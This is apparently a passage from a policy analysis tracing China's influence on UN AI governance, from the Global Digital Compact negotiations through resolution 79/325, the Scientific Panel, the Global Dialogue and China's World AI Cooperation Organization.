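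Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, counts the human rights language as a Western victory but argues that Russia and China still shifted digital governance towards states, because the Compact recognises a role for the General Assembly. That gives the two countries too much credit, since the zero draft, which the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors wrote, already had the Assembly setting up the AI bodies and reviewing the Compact every two years. The civil society groups that signed ARTICLE 19's *UN* statement welcomed the "explicit recognition of the multi-stakeholder model".

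China's clearest success in the text was a phrase about markets. Its 2023 paper called for an "open, inclusive, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for digital development". China and the G77 both repeated most of these words in April 2024, and in May a commitment to an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all" was added to the drafts. The adopted Compact keeps this commitment and links it to small businesses' ability to compete. The Compact also includes a commitment on stable supply chains for digital products, a theme of the 2023 paper that was missing from the digital economy section of the June draft. China can cite both commitments against export controls, as Fu did with similar wording in China's own resolution. But by 2024 the whole G77 was calling for the first, and many importing countries have their own reasons to want stable supply chains.

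### The Russian amendment

On the morning of the adoption, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin presented an amendment to the Pact for Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). It stated that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction (quoted in Ultes, *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action*, 2024). Vershinin complained that the coordinators had let Western countries dictate provisions and that delegations had never negotiated the Pact paragraph by paragraph. Mexico replied that there had been many rounds of talks and that nobody had raised the amendment's text during them.

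The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The vote was on whether to consider the amendment, not on its content. The motion passed 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions. China abstained and did not speak before the vote.

China gave no reason at the meeting for abstaining. It may have been reluctant to vote for the African motion because it had itself tried to put the principle of non-interference into the Compact, and reluctant to vote against it because it was courting the African Group's support on AI. The countries that had joined China against the advisory service split three ways: Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia also abstained, Iran and Syria voted with Russia, and Egypt voted with the African Group.

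The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Russia had warned that it would dissociate itself from parts of the result, and CEPA reports that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact.

China gave its assessment at a follow-up debate on 7 October, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Fu welcomed the "hard won" results and said the Pact and Compact had sent "a clear political signal" on AI. He warned against governance "monopolized by a small circle or small block". He did not mention human rights, the internet or sanctions, the subjects of most of China's failed amendments.

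He also interpreted the texts in China's favour. He called on governments to "uphold and maintain" the UN's leading role in AI governance, although the Compact gives the UN only an important role. He said that the Pact reaffirmed "across all areas of development" the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that rich countries owe more. The European Union's representative, who spoke next, said that the principle applied strictly to climate action. The American representative said that the Pact and its annexes created no new rights or obligations under international law.

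### AI and the money to pay for it

In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and left the design of both to later talks. They also promised developing countries more help with AI skills and infrastructure, and asked standards bodies to work together. Like China's July resolution, the Compact covers only non-military uses.

The biggest retreat from the zero draft was on funding. The facilitators had proposed a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, to launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions. Western governments questioned the need for new bodies, the G77 also wanted them only where they filled a gap, and China asked for full use of existing mechanisms. In the adopted text, member states instead ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of the Advisory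 Body's proposal for a fund. The European Union stressed in October that a fund was "only one potential option".

UN Secretary-General Guterres responded in report A/79/966, dated 2 July 2025. He still proposed a fund, but a much larger one, with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. He sorted countries into five levels of AI development, from 0 to 4. The money would go first to countries at level 0, which have little computing power or expertise and cannot attract private investors. Within two to four years, the fund should put a group of them on the way to level 1, where a country typically has a national AI strategy, basic computing facilities and some early applications. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

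Governments and foundations would provide the core of the fund. Large technology platforms could add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, again voluntarily. The report also suggests bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest an equal amount in AI. Debt relief could matter to China, a major lender to developing countries, though the report names no creditors. A separate platform would coordinate donors, and another mechanism would match gifts of computing power, data or training to countries that need them. China could offer its training courses through that mechanism without paying into the fund.

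Governments do not have to accept any of these options. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the milestone as completed because Guterres submitted his report. He was still asking for the fund at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026).

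## How far did China shape the UN's AI panel and dialogue?

In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both ideas from the Advisory Body. They left open who would choose the panel's members and what the dialogue could produce, and settled those questions in New York between January and August 2025. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks and wrote the drafts. The resulting resolution, 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).

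China's part in these talks is harder to trace than its part in the Compact because no Chinese amendments are publicly known. The detailed demands on record came from the G77 and China as a bloc, so they do not show what China itself wanted. Iraq read out the bloc's statements, and the G77 later thanked Kenya for representing it through eight months of negotiation.

### What the bloc asked for

On 19 February the G77 asked for an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In the IPCC, scientists write the reports, while governments meet as a plenary, elect a bureau to steer the work and approve the summary of each major report line by line. Under the G77's proposal, government representatives would make up the AI panel's plenary, states would elect its bureau, and independent experts would contribute to working groups.

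In their outline of 28 February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain described a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee open nominations. On 14 March the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary, since states would elect the bureau themselves.

For the Global Dialogue, the bloc wanted two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation and standards and another for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. It even objected to the outline describing the tracks as "connected".

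Developing countries had good reason to want a plenary, because every government would have a seat in it, while a small panel of experts leaves most of the UN's 193 members without a national on it. But a plenary would also have let governments, including China's, contest findings about their own companies or use of AI.

### Five drafts in four months

Costa Rica and Spain issued the zero draft on 19 March, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society, explains in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that the draft split the Scientific Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them. States would therefore have elected the larger group, but not the one that controlled the work.

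The International Chamber of Commerce quoted some of the draft in its comments (ICC, 2025). The quoted text tasked the Panel with assessing AI's "capabilities" and identifying gaps in capacity-building and biases in models. The Panel's adopted mandate includes none of these tasks, although the bloc had wanted studies of what developing countries lacked.

The 15 May revision came closest to the bloc's plan. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a committee of 20 would appoint the Panel's 40 members. Member states would nominate candidates for the committee, and a "Plenary on AI" would elect ten of them. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten committee members. This would have given the bloc something like a plenary, but also the kind of committee it had rejected.

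Three weeks later Costa Rica and Spain dropped both. Under the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the draft also made clear that the Panel's summary report would be non-prescriptive, meaning it could not tell governments what to do.

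The rules on membership then changed three more times. The third revision, published on 24 June, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and required the Secretary-General to consider nominations by member states. The fourth revision, published on 17 July, dropped both rules and limited the number of members from the same institution. The final text restored both rules and kept the limit on institutions.

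Meanwhile, the planned result of the Global Dialogue became weaker. The third revision provided for a resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review in 2027. The fourth replaced this with a declaration to be negotiated by governments. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* calls this the main change in that draft. The final text provides only for consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings".

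Nobody has published a record of who asked for these changes. Governments may have accepted a weaker result for the Dialogue in exchange for regaining a say in nominations, since both changes came at the same stage. China's influence on the subjects that the Dialogue will cover is equally unclear. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that open-source software and open AI models were added to the list in June. China had promoted open-source AI since 2023, but there is no public sign that it requested the addition.

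### What the bloc got

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August, according to its library record. The table compares the bloc's requests of February and March with the adopted text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Request by the G77 and China | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives in the Panel | No plenary; 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years |
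| A bureau that states elect | The Panel elects its own two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| No selection committee | No committee; the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with "due consideration" to states' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them |
| Annual reports, quarterly digests, special reports and new studies | One annual report on existing research, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
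| Separate government and stakeholder tracks | One multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments |
| No merging of the Dialogue with existing meetings, and no yearly change of location | A separate event of up to two days beside existing meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks | A summary by the co-chairs; later, consultations on "common understandings" |
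| No high-level review of either body | The Assembly may decide on their continuation when it reviews the Compact |
| Full transparency about funding | Donors' voluntary contributions are public |

The bloc failed to win its demands to put governments in charge of the science. The selection committee it opposed was dropped, but the Secretary-General took over most of the committee's job. The bloc had mixed results on how the Dialogue relates to existing meetings. In February it had asked for the Dialogue to align with key UN meetings, and in March it rejected only a merger with them. The Dialogue takes place next to other events but has its own co-chairs and topics.

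Governments kept some influence over the Panel. They can nominate candidates, the Assembly appoints the members, and the co-chairs discuss their work with the Assembly up to twice a year. But the limit of two members per nationality restricts China and the United States more than countries with few AI specialists. The environmental scientist Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, thinks the limit may exclude some of the best candidates while still allowing powerful states to exert influence quietly.

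The text is closer to what the European Union wanted. Denmark, speaking for the EU at the adoption, said the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a multi-stakeholder Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq said the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility", which is consistent with the table.

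China made few public remarks at the time, and none dealt with the Panel's structure. In May, between two readings of the drafts, Ambassador Fu Cong spoke of the UN's central role and of developing countries' equal right to AI, according to the China Daily article *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Minlu Zhang, 2025). At the adoption, China pointed to its new action plan and to the international organisation it wanted to found. Iran was much more direct, saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (quoted in Rahimi-Midani).

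One indirect clue to what China wanted is its statement that autumn to the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. China (2025) asked for consensus without exceptions in a new UN mechanism on cybersecurity, and for the question of stakeholders' attendance to be settled in a way that would not disrupt substantive discussions. Given those views, China would probably have liked separate tracks for the Global Dialogue. The statement is weak evidence about the Panel, because governments often want tighter control over security talks than over a scientific report.

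### Washington's objection and Ma Zhaoxu's principles

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without asking for a vote. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The US government stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

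China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke at both meetings. In the Security Council he condemned "high fences around a small yard", meaning US export controls. At the launch he presented five principles, in a speech published by the foreign ministry, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. He based them on the Global Governance Initiative, a broader set of ideas that Xi had just announced at a summit in Tianjin:

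1. **Sovereign equality:** all countries have a right to develop AI and to take part equally in decisions about it.
2. **International rule of law:** states should respect the UN Charter, avoid stretching the idea of national security too far and make sure that no country uses AI to dominate others.
3. **Multilateralism:** the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, and countries should coordinate their rules and technical standards.
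4. **A people-centred approach:** AI should advance civilisation and benefit every country.
5. **Real actions:** China will take concrete steps to carry out the Compact and its own 2024 resolution on capacity-building.

The second principle is awkward for China because in the Compact talks it had wanted states to act against online information that "endangers national security", a very broad use of the same concept. The speech also leaves out safety, including the risk-based testing and human control that make up a good part of the 2023 Initiative. Ma praised the new resolution as "a significant step forward" and did not complain that states lacked control of the Panel.

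Two Fudan University scholars, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), define the UN's role as "main channel" as connecting separate institutions, aligning their norms and providing public goods, with other actors' cooperation. They write that this role does not give the UN an exclusive right to lead. They add that the UN's tools are mostly non-binding and that the search for consensus keeps it away from sensitive subjects.

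The table gives little support to CSIS's view that US opposition reinforces a "leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill". The US had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit earlier in 2025, so it was already retreating from such agreements while governments were negotiating the resolution. Even so, the most state-centred demands failed. Countries other than China also filled the visible posts at the UN. Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue.

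This reading explains China's diplomacy better than it explains the resolution's text. China could present itself as the reliable partner just by attending and endorsing a resolution that most countries liked. CSIS also argues that the Dialogue matters less in the near term without the leading AI power, so any country that takes that power's place gains less from doing so.

### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

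China also worked outside the UN, releasing its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua, Liang counts six principles and 13 actions in the plan and claims that they reflect a broad international consensus. No UN body negotiated or adopted the plan. According to CSIS, the plan makes the UN the main forum for AI governance and links rule-making to closing the digital divide.

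Ma promoted the same general ideas at the conference. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists a people-centred approach, AI for good, fairness and joint governance. Three days earlier, the United States had published its own AI Action Plan, whose policies included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

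At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that WAICO's headquarters would provisionally be in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, and interpreted the project as a challenge to American influence over AI rules.

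A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Fudan University (2026) reported that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 36. No G7 country is among those named. The agreement's effective date is not publicly known.

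Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is only partly right, because in the Initiative China supported discussing an institution "within the United Nations framework". WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and China's description of the agreement does not place WAICO under the General Assembly.

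WAICO could still complement the UN. Ma hoped for "mutual reinforcement" between it and the Global Dialogue, and there is plenty of room for both to provide practical help. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and there was no agreement on his proposed fund for AI capacity-building. If WAICO paid for training or computing power in Togo or Laos, it would be funding work that the UN has not.

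Competition is more likely over rules. WAICO's stated aims include global governance of AI, which is also the Dialogue's subject. Its members could agree on standards first, then present them as a joint position when governments consult at the UN on common understandings. There is no public evidence that they have done this. But Jiang and Jiang argue that governance efforts outside the UN make it harder for the UN to lead, and that argument applies to WAICO in Shanghai as much as to an organisation in Paris or Washington.

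### The Panel and the first Dialogue in 2026

The Secretary-General's list of 40 experts reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. This time the United States insisted on a vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's European allies.

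Governments voted on the whole list, so they could not remove individual names. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian state institutions, but he was appointed with the rest. A state's nomination could therefore lead to a seat, even though the Secretary-General made the selection. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

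The Panel's two Chinese members are Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, China Daily). No country can have more than two members. Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, the Chinese members of the Advisory Body, did not join the Panel. After the vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

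The Panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel's 40 experts had completed it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The G77 welcomed the report's finding that computing power, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated, a point developing countries had been making for years. The finding is less comfortable for China, which has a large share of the industry. According to Xinhua, China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.

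In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated that the UN should be the main channel and gave a new definition of digital sovereignty. He said that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). In the 2023 Initiative, sovereignty mainly meant that foreign suppliers should obey local law. Jia's definition suits a country with AI products to sell, at a time when the United States is trying to get its partners to adopt American ones.

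China also joined the UN's new network of AI capacity-building centres, which launched in Geneva on the eve of the Dialogue. A Fudan University centre is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked for more money, technology transfer and practical help, and said member states "must remain at the centre" of the process. It did not revive the demand for a government plenary in the Panel. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs will lead the consultations on common understandings.
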